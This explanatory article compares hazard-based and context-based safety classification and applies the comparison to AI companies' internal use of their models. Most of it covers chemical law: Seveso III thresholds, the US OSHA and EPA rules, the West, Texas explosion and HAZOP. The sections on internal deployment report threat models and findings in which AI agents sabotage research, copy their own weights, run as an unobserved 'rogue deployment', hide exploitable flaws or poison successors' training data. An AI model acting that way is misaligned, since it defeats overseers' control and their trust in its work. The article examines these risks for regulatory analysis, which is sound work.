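# Hazard-based and deployment-context-based classification of AI systems

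## Hazard, exposure and context: what a classification is for

Classifying AI systems for safety means sorting them into groups so that a law or a company's policy can attach different duties to different groups. Hazard-based classification sorts systems by how much harm they can do. Deployment-context-based (or context-based) classification sorts them by what people use them for and in what setting. Both ideas are much older than AI. Chemical safety law has long started from the harm a substance can do, while speed limits depend on where people drive. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI adopted in 2024, draws on both ideas.

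The choice between hazard-based and context-based classification matters more now because AI companies use very capable systems internally, often to write code and run experiments for the next generation of systems. Such a system may have no customers or price, and its use may not appear on any list of dangerous uses.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

A hazard is a property that gives a thing the potential to cause harm, whatever the circumstances. Exposure is the contact between a hazard and the people, property or systems it could harm. Risk combines the probability and severity of harm, and it depends on both hazard and exposure.

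EUFIC's *Hazard vs. Risk* (2024), a leaflet from a European food-information body, illustrates the difference with a pedestrian crossing a road. The cars are the hazard, and the risk of an accident is high on a highway and low on a country road. The cars are just as heavy on either road, but the pedestrian meets far more of them on the highway. A footbridge would remove nearly all of the exposure without changing the hazard.

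Everyday definitions of risk often leave out severity. The European Food Safety Authority's short explainer, *Hazard vs. Risk*, mentions only the likelihood of harm. The AI Act's definition rightly includes severity, because without it a one-in-a-million chance of a grazed knee would rank equally with a one-in-a-million chance of an explosion.

### Two places to look for the danger

Road law classifies by both hazard and context. A driver needs a special licence for a heavy lorry, whatever it carries, because of the harm it can do in a collision. The low speed limit outside a school depends on the place and applies to lorries and small cars alike.

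Classifying by hazard means assuming that the danger lies mostly in the thing itself, wherever it is used. This is sensible when the thing could do great harm almost anywhere once control of it fails, or when nobody can foresee all its uses. The drawback is that careful owners carry the same burden as careless ones. Classifying by hazard also requires a measurable property that tracks the harm reasonably well.

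Classifying AI systems by context assumes that the danger lies mostly in how they are used. Software that ranks films can also rank job applicants, and only the second use can deprive someone of a livelihood. A law based on this assumption can leave film ranking unregulated. But someone has to foresee the dangerous uses and list them, and each system needs a use that officials can identify.

That last requirement is hard to meet for general-purpose AI models, the AI Act's term for models that can competently do a wide range of tasks. A model is the trained network itself, stored as a very large file of numbers called weights; a system is the model together with the software and tools around it. The same model may draft letters and look for security flaws. If classified by use, it belongs to many classes at once, or to none until somebody builds something with it.

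### The same weedkiller, two answers

Glyphosate, the active ingredient of the weedkiller Roundup, shows how much the results of the two approaches can differ. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". IARC (2015) based this on "limited" evidence of cancer in people and "sufficient" evidence in laboratory animals, supported by "strong" evidence of genetic damage. The agency stated explicitly that this was a hazard classification, which describes the strength of the evidence that glyphosate *can* cause cancer. It does not measure the probability that someone will develop cancer, which depends on, among other things, the type and extent of exposure.

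In November of the same year EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in humans. Its announcement, *Glyphosate*, also gave limits on exposure, as risk assessments typically do. A consumer could take in 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk, or 35 milligrams a day for a person weighing 70 kilograms.

Regulators usually explain the clash by saying that the two bodies had different jobs. The APVMA, Australia's pesticides regulator, says in *What is the IARC?* that IARC identifies cancer hazards "even when risks appear to be low", so its findings are not directly comparable with risk assessments. This is right as far as it goes, because a substance can be capable of causing cancer and still cause almost none at the doses people encounter.

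The distinction between hazard and risk only partly explains the disagreement, because EFSA also rejected IARC's hazard finding, announcing that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. EFSA attributed the disagreement partly to studies that IARC had not assessed. IARC accepts only publicly available data.

The EU's later review of glyphosate separated hazard classification from risk assessment. Ryan and Rasenberg (2023), who both work at the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), explain in *EU hazard classification of glyphosate* that ECHA judges the substance's intrinsic properties and EFSA then combines the result with information about use. In 2022, ECHA's committee found no justification for classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen. EFSA's July 2023 conclusion, *Glyphosate*, identified no critical areas of concern but found a high long-term risk to wild mammals in 12 of the 23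 proposed uses. The risks therefore differed considerably between uses, even though the substance had a single hazard classification.

Whether glyphosate causes cancer is still disputed. Henderson's *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data* reports that on 8 September 2026 ECHA's committee kept to its view that it does not, after looking at a study that found tumours in rats at doses the EU considers safe. In November, Inland News Today's *Federal scientists flag new cancer concerns with common herbicide* (2026) described new reviews by scientists at the US National Institutes of Health that support the opposite view. A substance's hazard class therefore depends on which studies the classifiers admit and how much proof they want, and there is no reason to expect AI models to be easier to classify.

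### A class does nothing until a duty begins

EFSA's *Glyphosate* overview explains that the European Commission approves the substance and national authorities authorise each product. ECHA and EFSA do not decide whether a farmer may spray it. Safety law generally separates assessment from decision in this way. A class affects people only once a rule specifies who owes which duties because of it, and from when. The event that starts the duties is called the trigger. It might be holding a given quantity of a chemical, finishing a training run, or placing a product on the market, which is the trigger the AI Act uses for general-purpose models.

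Suppose a country sorts its lorries perfectly by weight but requires a special licence for heavy ones only on public roads. A haulage firm may then let an untrained driver reverse a forty-tonne lorry around a yard full of its own workers. The classification is correct, but the licence requirement doesn't protect these workers because it doesn't apply in the yard.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a powerful model can endanger the public before its release. It observes that testing cars for crashes and toys for choking before sale is early enough, because these products mainly endanger the customer. With a powerful AI model, thieves can steal the weights and employees can misuse the model in secret before release. An AI agent, a system that uses tools, such as running code,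 to pursue a task over many steps with little human direction, may also pursue goals that nobody intended. For example, it could sabotage research or copy its own weights off the company's computers, and METR thinks some of this could happen during training. METR compares powerful AI to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where researchers and developers must take strong security measures long before deployment.

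In January 2025, METR was arguing from what could happen and cited no incident of this kind. It accepted that tests before release prevent many harms and are probably necessary, but claimed that they come too late for some dangers. A remark about undoing decisions clarifies this claim. A company can end misuse by outsiders by withdrawing a model from the public, and can end the risks of internal use by stopping that use. But halting training does not end the risk of theft, because the company still has the weights. Dangers begin at different points in a model's life, and a trigger can address in time only those that begin after it.

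### Internal deployment

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model or system only within the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes this use, in which the system already does useful work, from development, in which people are still building a tool that nobody relies on yet.

The word "only" in the usual definition is open to dispute. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) instead count any model that performs "privileged tasks" inside the company, meaning tasks that materially shape its AI research, development or operating infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. Unlike the usual definition, theirs includes a publicly sold model that also generates training data for its successor, and excludes a private model used only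 to plan the canteen menu.

Kwon and Casper describe how internal use of AI systems differs from public release. Before a release, companies train a model to refuse harmful requests and add filters. Internally, staff often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, since the company knows its users and refusals get in the way of research. Internal systems also have wider permissions. A research system may be able to read the company's private code, write experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems, and employees may be free to rewrite its standing instructions. Removing the refusals changes the hazard, and granting the wider permissions changes the exposure.

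An internal system also changes constantly. Customers want a stable version, but engineers inside the company don't face that pressure and can retrain a system on their own code, connect it to new tools or split it into variants. Kwon and Casper imagine engineers adjusting a system every day through February after an assessment in January. By March it may be able to do substantially more, although no single change looked important.

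Internal use also lacks outside observers. A public model attracts user complaints, academic tests, press coverage and the attention of competitors. Internal use attracts none of these, so outsiders learn what the company chooses to disclose. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on releases.

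Outside observers now have some view of how AI companies use their models internally. In the first half of 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them (*Progress Report*, 2026). METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. Charnock and colleagues mention a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. This scrutiny evidently finds problems, but METR has no legal power to insist on it.

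Internal deployment is safer than public release in some respects. The company controls the machines, and outsiders cannot use the model to help make a weapon unless someone steals it. Kwon and Casper worry most that internal deployment affects later releases, because companies use their internal models to build future public ones. Charnock and colleagues write that a misaligned or compromised model used this way could manipulate safety research, hide exploitable flaws in code or poison its successors' training data.

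### Four questions

Four questions cover most of the differences between safety regimes that matter for internal use, and they apply to both chlorine tanks and language models.

Regulators can seldom measure harm in advance, so they rely on a proxy. For a chemical, this may be the quantity in tonnes. For an AI model, it may be a test score or training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. A law based on context instead uses the purpose that the provider declares. Any of these can mislead. Charnock and colleagues point out that the computing power a company uses to run a model can raise its abilities far beyond what one would expect from its training compute, and that demanding tests of AI agents are hard to run reliably.

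The event that starts the duties has to come early enough, and people have to be able to recognise it when it happens. A sale has a date, but Kwon and Casper observe that an internal model may go from being an experiment to being relied on daily without any moment that clearly counts as deployment.

A law may explicitly include or exclude the use of an AI system inside the developer's own organisation, or it may rely on a term like "deploy" whose meaning is open to dispute. Even clear wording is of little help if the authority does not know that the system exists. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need facts about a system to establish that the law covers it, but may have no power to demand those facts until they have done so.

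The law has good reasons to treat research leniently, since rules designed for finished products can stifle exploratory work. With AI, however, research is unusually hard to separate from deployment. When a company's model designs and runs experiments for the next model, it is taking part in research and also doing the job the company deployed it to do. A broad research exemption could release this use from every duty, but Kwon and Casper warn that a narrow one could place unintended burdens on legitimate research.

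## Chemical plants: duties that begin at a threshold quantity

A company in the EU that keeps at least a set quantity of a dangerous substance on its site has safety duties, regardless of how it plans to use the substance or whether it sells any. These duties come from the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), commonly called Seveso III. The directive is named after an Italian town near a chemical plant where a reactor overheated in July 1976 and released a cloud containing dioxin, an extremely poisonous compound that nobody had meant to make.

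Whether a site falls under the law depends on the hazards and quantities of the substances present, not on the operator's line of business. In 2022 the law applied to 11,059 sites, according to the European Commission's *The Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025). Of these, 15% were in power generation, supply and distribution, 11% in fuel storage, and 9% in wholesale and retail. A law that listed dangerous industries could easily have missed wholesalers, since few people would think of them as chemical plants.

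### Categories, names and quantities

The European Union sets the thresholds in the two parts of Annex I to the directive. Part 1 lists categories of health, physical, environmental and other hazards, each with two threshold quantities in tonnes. A site that reaches the first threshold belongs to the lower tier and has basic duties, while one that reaches the second belongs to the upper tier and has many more.

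The thresholds are lower for more hazardous substances. They are 5 and 20 tonnes for the most acutely poisonous substances, 10 and 50 tonnes for the more dangerous explosives, and 5,000 and 50,000 tonnes for ordinary flammable liquids.

Part 2 lists 48 named substances or groups of substances, with thresholds that override those in Part 1. The thresholds are 10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine, and 50 and 200 tonnes for anhydrous (water-free) ammonia, which is common in refrigeration and fertiliser production. A named substance's thresholds can be stricter than those in Part 1. For example, hydrogen's lower threshold is 5 tonnes, half the general one for flammable gases.

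Because Part 1 uses categories, the directive covers a newly invented poison once it has a hazard class, and nobody has to add its name to a list. Waste and other materials outside the EU's classification system go provisionally into the category they most resemble. If the European Commission finds that a substance could not in practice cause a major accident, it can propose legislation to exclude that substance.

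A chemical's weight in tonnes is a good proxy for harm because an inspector can check it on a gauge or delivery note, and because twice as much chlorine can poison roughly twice as much air. Some AI laws set their thresholds in training compute, which is also fairly easy to count but much more weakly related to harm.

### Adding up the fractions

A site may hold many dangerous substances, each just below its threshold. To deal with this, the directive has a summation rule. The operator divides the quantity of each substance by that substance's threshold and adds the results:

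q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

Here q is the quantity on the site and Q the threshold. If the sum is at least 1, the directive applies.

A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of anhydrous ammonia is below the lower threshold for each substance, which is 10 tonnes for chlorine and 50 for ammonia. But 6/10 + 25/50 = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, which is above 1, so the site belongs at least to the lower tier. The operator then repeats the sum with the upper thresholds and gets 6/25 + 25/200 = 0.24 + 0.125 = 0.365, which is below 1, so the site stays out of the upper tier.

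The operator calculates a separate sum for health, physical and environmental hazards. Chlorine and ammonia are both poisonous to inhale, so both count toward the health sum. A poison at 0.6 of its threshold and a liquid at 0.6 that is flammable but harmless to breathe would not add up to 1.2, because they belong in different sums. Operators may also ignore stocks of up to 2% of the threshold (200 kilograms for chlorine) if these are kept where they could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site.

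The rule is crude in that it simply adds dangers together. Chlorine and ammonia can react dangerously with each other, but the sum is 1.1 whether the two tanks stand side by side or at opposite ends of the site. Still, the rule stops a site from avoiding the duties by keeping each substance below its own threshold. The EU AI Act has no equivalent for its training-compute threshold, which applies to each model separately, however many models a company runs together.

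### What the operator must do

Every operator under the directive must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and be able to prove this to the authority at any time. The operator must notify the authority of the substances, their quantities and physical form, the activity on the site, and the site's surroundings. It must also write a major-accident prevention policy, put it into practice and review it at least every five years.

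In the upper tier, the operator must also produce a safety report that identifies the ways a major accident could happen and demonstrates that the plant's design, operation and maintenance take account of them. The authority examines the report and gives the operator its conclusions before construction or operation begins. The operator draws up an emergency plan for the site, and public authorities draw up another for the surrounding area. People who might be affected, and nearby schools and hospitals, must receive instructions on what to do in an accident without having to ask for them.

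Inspectors must visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least every three years, unless the authority has set its own intervals after a systematic appraisal of the hazards. If an operator's precautions are seriously deficient, the member state must forbid use of the site. Such closures are rare. Between 2019 and 2022, nine countries told the European Commission that they had closed a total of 67 sites for this reason. Public authorities also miss some of their own deadlines. In 2022, they had not tested 21% of the emergency plans for the surroundings of upper-tier sites within the three-year limit, which governments usually blamed on the pandemic.

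The Commission believes that the directive contributes significantly to keeping major accidents rare. Its database lists 62 major accidents from 2019 to 2022, which is not many for some 11,000 sites. But this is weak evidence of the directive's effect, since nobody knows how many accidents the same sites would have had without it, and reports can take two years to appear.

In Seveso III, context matters mostly after hazard and quantity have brought a site under the law. Authorities must identify sites so close together that an accident at one could set off or worsen an accident at another. They must also consider the distance to homes and busy public places when they decide where new plants may go. A plant with 10 tonnes of chlorine is in the lower tier whether it is remote or beside a school, although the one beside a school may need much stronger precautions.

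### Presence is enough

Seveso III applies where dangerous substances are present in sufficient quantity. Anticipated presence also counts, so the duties begin before the substances arrive. An operator planning a new plant must notify the authority a reasonable time before construction or operation starts.

The directive's duties apply even if the operator never sells the substance and uses it only within its own organisation. The definition of a dangerous substance includes raw materials, by-products, residues and intermediates, many of which never leave the plant. Methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, was an intermediate in making pesticide. Its threshold in Annex I is only 150 kilograms. The directive largely stops applying when a substance is sold and leaves by road or rail, because it excludes most transport outside the site. It also excludes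 military establishments, most mining and offshore extraction, and hazards from ionising radiation.

The European Union's definition of presence includes substances that are not on the site but "which it is reasonable to foresee may be generated during loss of control" of a process. The Seveso accident shows why, because the plant had no stock of dioxin but an overheated reactor could make some. Annex I now sets a one-kilogram threshold for these dioxins, and operators have to count both what their tanks contain and what a runaway reaction could foreseeably produce.

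A corresponding rule for AI would apply to models based on what they could do if their controls failed, as well as what their developers use them for. A model that writes code inside one company could then come under the law because it could break into other companies' computers, even if it had no customers or declared purpose.

After the first assessment, Seveso III still requires the operator to inform the authority before any significant increase in the quantity of a substance or significant change in the process. Kwon and Casper's imagined engineers, who make daily adjustments, would have more trouble with such a rule than a plant manager, because the combined effect of many small improvements to a model may not be apparent until somebody tests it again, whereas a gauge eventually shows the effect of many small deliveries of chlorine.

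Seveso III also reduces the circular problem Kwon and Casper describe, in which regulators need facts before they may demand them. It requires operators to come forward, and it requires inspections that do not depend on receiving the operator's reports. An operator could still hide a tank, but tanks are large, and suppliers and lorry drivers know about them. The weights of an AI model are easier to hide because they fit on a few disks.

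### The American rules

The United States has two main federal rules on chemical accidents. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, enforces the Process Safety Management standard. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which protects the public and the environment, runs the Risk Management Program. Each rule is based on a list of chemicals with threshold quantities in pounds.

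The thresholds for chlorine and ammonia appear in OSHA's *List of Highly Hazardous Chemicals, Toxics and Reactives (Mandatory)* and in a copy of EPA's list published by Forsyth County, North Carolina. They are much lower than the European ones:

| Rule | Where the operator counts | Chlorine | Anhydrous ammonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seveso III, lower tier | Whole site | 10 t | 50 t |
| Seveso III, upper tier | Whole site | 25 t | 200 t |
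| OSHA | Each process | 1,500 lb (0.68 t) | 10,000 lb (4.5 t) |
| EPA | Each process | 2,500 lb (1.1 t) | 10,000 lb (4.5 t) |

The site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 of ammonia, which only just enters Seveso's lower tier, would exceed both American thresholds several times over if it kept each chemical in a single process. But the American rules are less strict in one way, since they don't add up fractions of the thresholds for different toxic chemicals. A plant with 1,400 pounds of chlorine and 9,000 pounds of ammonia would fall under neither rule, although it has more than 90% of OSHA's threshold quantity for chlorine and 90% of that for ammonia.

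Because the threshold applies to each process, companies could try to stay below it by dividing their stock among several tanks, but OSHA's definition of a process limits this. The federal regulation *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR) treats interconnected vessels as a single process, and does the same for separate vessels close enough for one release to involve both. Storage alone also counts as a process. Companies under the standard must analyse the hazards of each process, and HAZOP, the subject of the next section, is one of the permitted methods.

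The two agencies set different thresholds for chlorine. EPA's *Clean Air Act 112(r)*, a set of answers to companies' questions, confirms that a site can exceed OSHA's threshold and still be outside EPA's program, as it would with a tank holding 2,000 pounds. Chemists can establish how poisonous chlorine is, but the amount that justifies a legal duty is a matter of policy.

EPA's program uses context more than OSHA's standard does. The eCFR's *§ 68.10 Applicability* divides covered processes into three levels. For Program 1, the least demanding, the operator must calculate how far a worst-case release would spread before it fell below a specified level of danger, and that distance must be shorter than the distance to the nearest place where the public could be exposed. The process must also have caused no off-site death, injury or environmental response in the previous five years, and the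 operator must have coordinated its emergency procedures with local responders. Program 3, the most demanding, covers processes that don't qualify for Program 1 and either belong to certain industries or fall under OSHA's standard, while Program 2 covers the rest.

A farm supplier with an ammonia tank in open country may have lighter duties than one with an identical tank in a town. The law still covers the rural tank, because coverage depends on the quantity stored. If the process no longer meets the conditions for its level, for example because somebody builds houses nearby, the operator must move it to another level. This is a sensible way to combine hazard and context, but it relies on the operator being able to calculate how far the harm could reach. Distance limits the harm from a chlorine cloud, which thins out as it spreads, but not the harm from stolen model weights.

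The duties under EPA's rule have been politically unstable. According to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026), the agency added requirements in 2017, most of which never took effect, then rescinded or modified some of them in 2019 and restored many in 2024. In February 2026 it proposed to cut them back again where it saw no specific data showing that they reduce accidental releases. The comment period ended on 11 May, according to EPA's *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule*. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year, in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). Under the 2024 version, companies have until May 2027 to comply with provisions on third-party audits and the analysis of safer technology.

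### Dangerous chemicals outside the lists

Safety rules that apply only to listed chemicals do not protect people from chemicals missing from the list. In 2002, the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal body that investigates chemical accidents but cannot make rules, studied this problem for reactive hazards. These arise when chemicals decompose or react in a way that suddenly releases heat, pressure or poisonous gas.

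The board found 167 serious reactive incidents in the United States between 1980 and 2001, 48 of which killed a total of 108 people. More than half of the 167 incidents involved chemicals that neither OSHA's nor EPA's rules covered, according to the CSB's *Status Change Summary* on its advice to OSHA. About 30% happened at industrial sites that used chemicals in bulk but did not manufacture them.

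These figures do not give accident rates for listed and unlisted chemicals, because the board did not count the plants that had no accidents. They do show that the unlisted chemicals were dangerous. ISHN's *Reactives need tighter regulation, says U.S. Chemical Safety Board*, an article in a trade magazine for safety managers, reports the board's conclusion that lists are an inadequate way to decide which reactive hazards the law should cover. The board thought that regulators also needed to address combinations of chemicals and the conditions of particular processes, and that a standard rating of each chemical's instability would not be enough by itself either.

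Even a careful list of hazardous substances can miss hazards that do not come from any one substance alone. Two chemicals may each be fairly safe in their own drums but explode when mixed, and a compound that is stable at room temperature may not be stable in a hot dryer. AI models pose a similar difficulty, since what a model can do depends partly on the tools and permissions people give it.

In 2002 the CSB recommended that both agencies extend their rules to reactive hazards. OSHA gave no date for a decision, and the CSB's chair, Carolyn Merritt, wrote to the agency's head that the board was "disappointed", ISHN's *Chemical Safety Board irate at OSHA* reported. More than a decade later, the CSB's *West Preliminary Findings* noted that neither agency had acted on the recommendation. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, describes a later accident at the chemical company Optima, where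 neither rule covered a drying process involving a reactive chemical. Optima had no process safety programme, and the CSB again criticised the reliance on fixed lists.

### West, Texas

On 17 April 2013 a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company, a storage and distribution business in the town of West, Texas. The fire heated a store of fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate, and about thirty tons of it exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured more than 260, according to the CSB's *Chemical Safety Board to Vote on Final Report* (2016). Twelve of the dead were emergency responders and three were members of the public, according to the CSB's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016).

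Ammonium nitrate was on neither federal list. The company also stored ammonia, which was on EPA's list, so it had to take precautions for the ammonia that it did not have to take for the ammonium nitrate. Safety News Alert's *Multiple failures, including by regulators, led to explosion that claimed 15 lives* reports the board's finding that OSHA had inadvertently left ammonium nitrate off its list, although its reactivity would have qualified it. OSHA must have known of the omission by the late 1990s, when it considered adding ammonium nitrate and other highly reactive chemicals. It shelved the proposal in 2001.

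Another OSHA standard, on explosives and blasting agents, contained a section on ammonium nitrate. But the Texas Farm Bureau's *Federal report released on West Fertilizer explosion* states that it was little known in the fertiliser industry, partly because its application was unclear, and that OSHA had rarely used it against fertiliser businesses. The CSB also could find no federal, state or local context-based standard that restricted the storage of ammonium nitrate near homes, schools or hospitals.

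The fertiliser trade opposed adding ammonium nitrate to either list. In Feedstuffs' *West Fertilizer explosion scrutinized*, the Agricultural Retailers Association argued that a dry solid poses no danger of release into the air, the main concern of EPA's program, and that OSHA's standard was meant for factories, not distribution centres like the one in West. Neither argument is very convincing, because EPA's conditions for Program 1 take account of blast injuries and OSHA's definition of a process includes storage. The association had a better point when it said that OSHA could already regulate the fertiliser under its explosives standard, but that power had done little to protect West.

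Adding ammonium nitrate to a list might not have been enough, because OSHA's standard exempts retail facilities, and a business that sold supplies to local farmers might have claimed to be one. The European list names ammonium nitrate four times. For ordinary-grade fertiliser, the lower threshold is 1,250 tonnes, so a European plant with 30 American tons (about 27 tonnes) would fall far below it. But for fertiliser that fails a detonation test, the threshold is 10 tonnes, and the same stock would put the plant in the lower tier.

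A test on clean fertiliser also doesn't show how it will behave in a fire. According to Safety News Alert's summary, one of the board's explanations for the explosion was that soot, molten asphalt and molten plastic from a conveyor had contaminated the ammonium nitrate and turned it into an explosive mixture. A regulator who relies on quantities and grades has to allow for such contamination, either by setting the threshold low or by requiring companies to study what could go wrong on their own premises.

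After the explosion, the CSB asked EPA to add ammonium nitrate to its list. EPA left it out of its 2017 amendments and told the board that it planned no immediate action. The CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2019) explains why the board closed the recommendation in March 2019 with the verdict "unacceptable". In February 2023, almost ten years after the explosion, EPA said that it intended to evaluate adding the chemical in a future action, but this was not a decision to list it. The board reclassified the recommendation as open, with an acceptable response, according to the CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2023).

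Lists can fail even when regulators overlook nothing, because each addition or removal is a separate decision that an industry can contest. EPA's first list had three categories, including explosives (EPA, 1994), but the agency later dropped that category. A law that relies on names will therefore tend to lag behind what is known about the danger. A law based on properties, like Part 1 of Seveso's annex, is less vulnerable to this delay, though somebody still has to test the substance.

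### Small amounts for research

Chemistry laboratories handle some of the most dangerous substances, but usually in small amounts and with oversight from people who understand them. Under EPA's program, a company need not count a substance toward the threshold if it makes, processes or uses the substance in a laboratory under the supervision of a technically qualified person (eCFR, *§ 68.115 Threshold determination*).

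The exemption does not apply to the production of specialty chemicals, to work outside the laboratory, or to pilot plants, where engineers try out a process on a larger scale before building the full version. A pilot plant serves research, but it can hold enough material to hurt people outside the plant. EPA also advises that chemicals in a storeroom outside the laboratory count towards the threshold, even if researchers will eventually use all of them in the laboratory.

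Seveso III has no exemption for laboratories and hardly needs one. Few laboratories keep 10 tonnes of chlorine, and one that did would be as dangerous to its neighbours as a factory. The thresholds exempt small-scale research from these duties without anyone having to decide what counts as research.

The REACH regulation of 2006, the EU's general law on chemicals, exempts scientific research and development from its restrictions on particular substances and from its requirement to seek authorisation for those of very high concern. The exemption depends on both purpose and quantity, because REACH defines scientific research and development as experimentation, analysis or chemical research under controlled conditions, in a volume of less than one tonne a year. A chemist who needs two tonnes a year cannot use the exemption, even if the work has the same purpose and is done just as carefully.

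All of these rules protect research only on a small scale, and none gives a company unlimited freedom because its purpose is scientific. The same principle would be awkward for AI companies, because their researchers often work with their most capable models long before customers do. A limit on scale strict enough to matter would exclude much of the research the companies care about most.

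## HAZOP: finding hazards in a particular process

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team examines one design in the setting where it will operate and asks how each part could depart from what the designers intended. The team produces a list of problems and the people who must deal with them. A HAZOP does not assign the design to a class, although people often group it with hazard classification. Two plants that each hold ten tonnes of chlorine belong to the same Seveso tier, but their HAZOPs will differ wherever their pipes, alarms or staff differ.

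Engineers at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries developed HAZOP in the 1960s. In 1963, three people spent three days a week for four months questioning the design of a phenol plant. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) now publishes a guide to the method, IEC 61882. The first edition, published in Britain as BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), described HAZOP as a way to identify hazards, while the current edition, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), describes it as a way to identify risks. The newer description is more accurate because the team examines causes and consequences at a particular site as well as the substances in the pipes.

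### How a study works

BSI recommends a team of at least four people and rarely more than seven, because larger teams work more slowly. The team includes a designer, someone who will use the system, and a trained leader who is not closely involved in the project. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), written for hazardous industries in the Australian state, add that at least one member must have the authority to approve design changes, including expensive ones.

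The team first divides the design into parts, often called nodes, such as a length of pipe with its pump. Complex or very dangerous systems need smaller nodes. For each node the team agrees on the design intent, which is the behaviour the designers want from it. It then takes a parameter of the node, such as flow or temperature, and combines it with a series of guide words:

| Guide word | Meaning |
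|---|---|
| No | The intended thing does not happen at all |
| More, less | The quantity is too high or too low |
| As well as | Something extra happens |
| Part of | Only some of the intended thing happens |
| Reverse | The opposite happens |
| Other than | Something else happens instead |
| Early, late | The timing is wrong by the clock |
| Before, after | The order of steps is wrong |

"More" and "temperature" together give overheating. Some combinations make no sense for a given node, and the team skips them.

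When a deviation is credible, the team identifies its causes and consequences. It then notes the existing safeguards, decides whether they are enough, and names a person to take any further action. BSI warns that the team should still record the problem when a safeguard exists. The New South Wales Department of Planning wants safeguards recorded even when no further action is needed, because otherwise someone may later remove one without knowing what it was for.

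The team's main task is to find problems, and it can leave difficult solutions for later. The work gets tedious, so the Department suggests sessions of no more than half a day when a study lasts several days. A medium-sized chemical plant may need about 40 meetings.

### A pipe that feeds a reactor

BSI introduces the method with a simple plant that pumps two materials, A and B, into a reactor, where they combine to form a product. The reactor must always contain more A than B, or it may explode. The node is the pipe that carries A from its tank to the reactor, including the pump. The design intent is to transfer A continuously, at a higher rate than B. Slightly simplified, three of the rows are:

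| Deviation | Possible causes | Consequences | Existing safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No** flow of A | Pump A stops, or something blocks the pipe | Explosion | None | Measure the flow of A, and stop pump B automatically if it falls too low |
| **Reverse** flow | The pressure in the reactor exceeds the pressure from the pump | Material from the reactor contaminates the tank | None | Consider a valve that lets material through in one direction only |
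| Another material **as well as** A | A contaminated delivery | Unknown | Staff analyse each tanker's contents before unloading | Check the operating procedure |

The explosion in the first row depends on the ratio between two flows, which makes it the kind of reactive hazard that the CSB found missing from the American lists. The team protects the pipe for A by stopping the pump for B, which is outside the node. In a later row, on a fracture of the pipe, the team adds that the automatic stop must act quickly enough to prevent an explosion, which no one could have learned from a hazard class for A or B.

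### Who has to do the analysis

The HAZOP method does not set a threshold for when a study is required. Under BSI's guide, the project manager decides when one is necessary, and a company that sees no need for a study can skip it unless the law requires it. New South Wales can require a HAZOP as a condition of planning consent for a hazardous development, and the company then typically has to submit the chairperson's name for approval before the study begins.

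The American OSHA standard requires a company to carry out a process hazard analysis, a systematic study of what could go wrong, for any process at or above the threshold quantities in the previous section. The current text in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) names six acceptable methods, including HAZOP, checklists and fault tree analysis, and also allows an appropriate equivalent. The team must include an employee with experience of that particular process. It must consider earlier incidents that could have led to a catastrophe, the location of the plant, human factors, and what would happen if the safeguards failed.

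The law's only measurement is therefore the quantity of the chemical, which determines who must look for hazards. The analysis itself is mostly judgement and does not have to produce a score. This makes a crude threshold more tolerable than it would be if it also determined the precautions. But a company like Optima, whose process the standard does not cover, has no duty under it to look for hazards.

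Before a new plant starts up, the company must complete the analysis and resolve or implement its recommendations. A team must update and revalidate the analysis at least every five years. Between these reviews, the company must follow written procedures for what the standard calls management of change. Before changing the chemicals, equipment, technology or operating procedures, it must consider the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety and who must authorise it. Before the process restarts, it must train the workers whose jobs the change affects. The only changes exempt from these procedures are "replacements in kind", which satisfy the existing design specification.

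This standard covers internal use because it defines a process as any use, storage, manufacturing, handling or on-site movement of a listed chemical, whether or not the company sells anything. It excludes retail facilities, oil and gas drilling and servicing, and remote facilities that normally have no staff. It does not exclude laboratories, although EPA's program partly does. A research group whose process reaches the threshold therefore has to analyse it, just as a manufacturer would.

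A law on AI could have the same two steps. A capability test, or a cruder measure such as training compute, would determine which companies have to look for hazards. Each of these companies would then study its own internal deployments before starting them. The regulator would need people who can tell a serious study from a perfunctory one, but it would not need to predict every dangerous use itself.

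### An AI agent on a computing cluster

Engineers already apply HAZOP to computers. In BSI's version of the guide words for programmable electronics, "no" means no data or control signal passes, and "more" means data passes faster than intended. The New South Wales Department of Planning describes a separate computer HAZOP, or CHAZOP, for plants with complex control systems.

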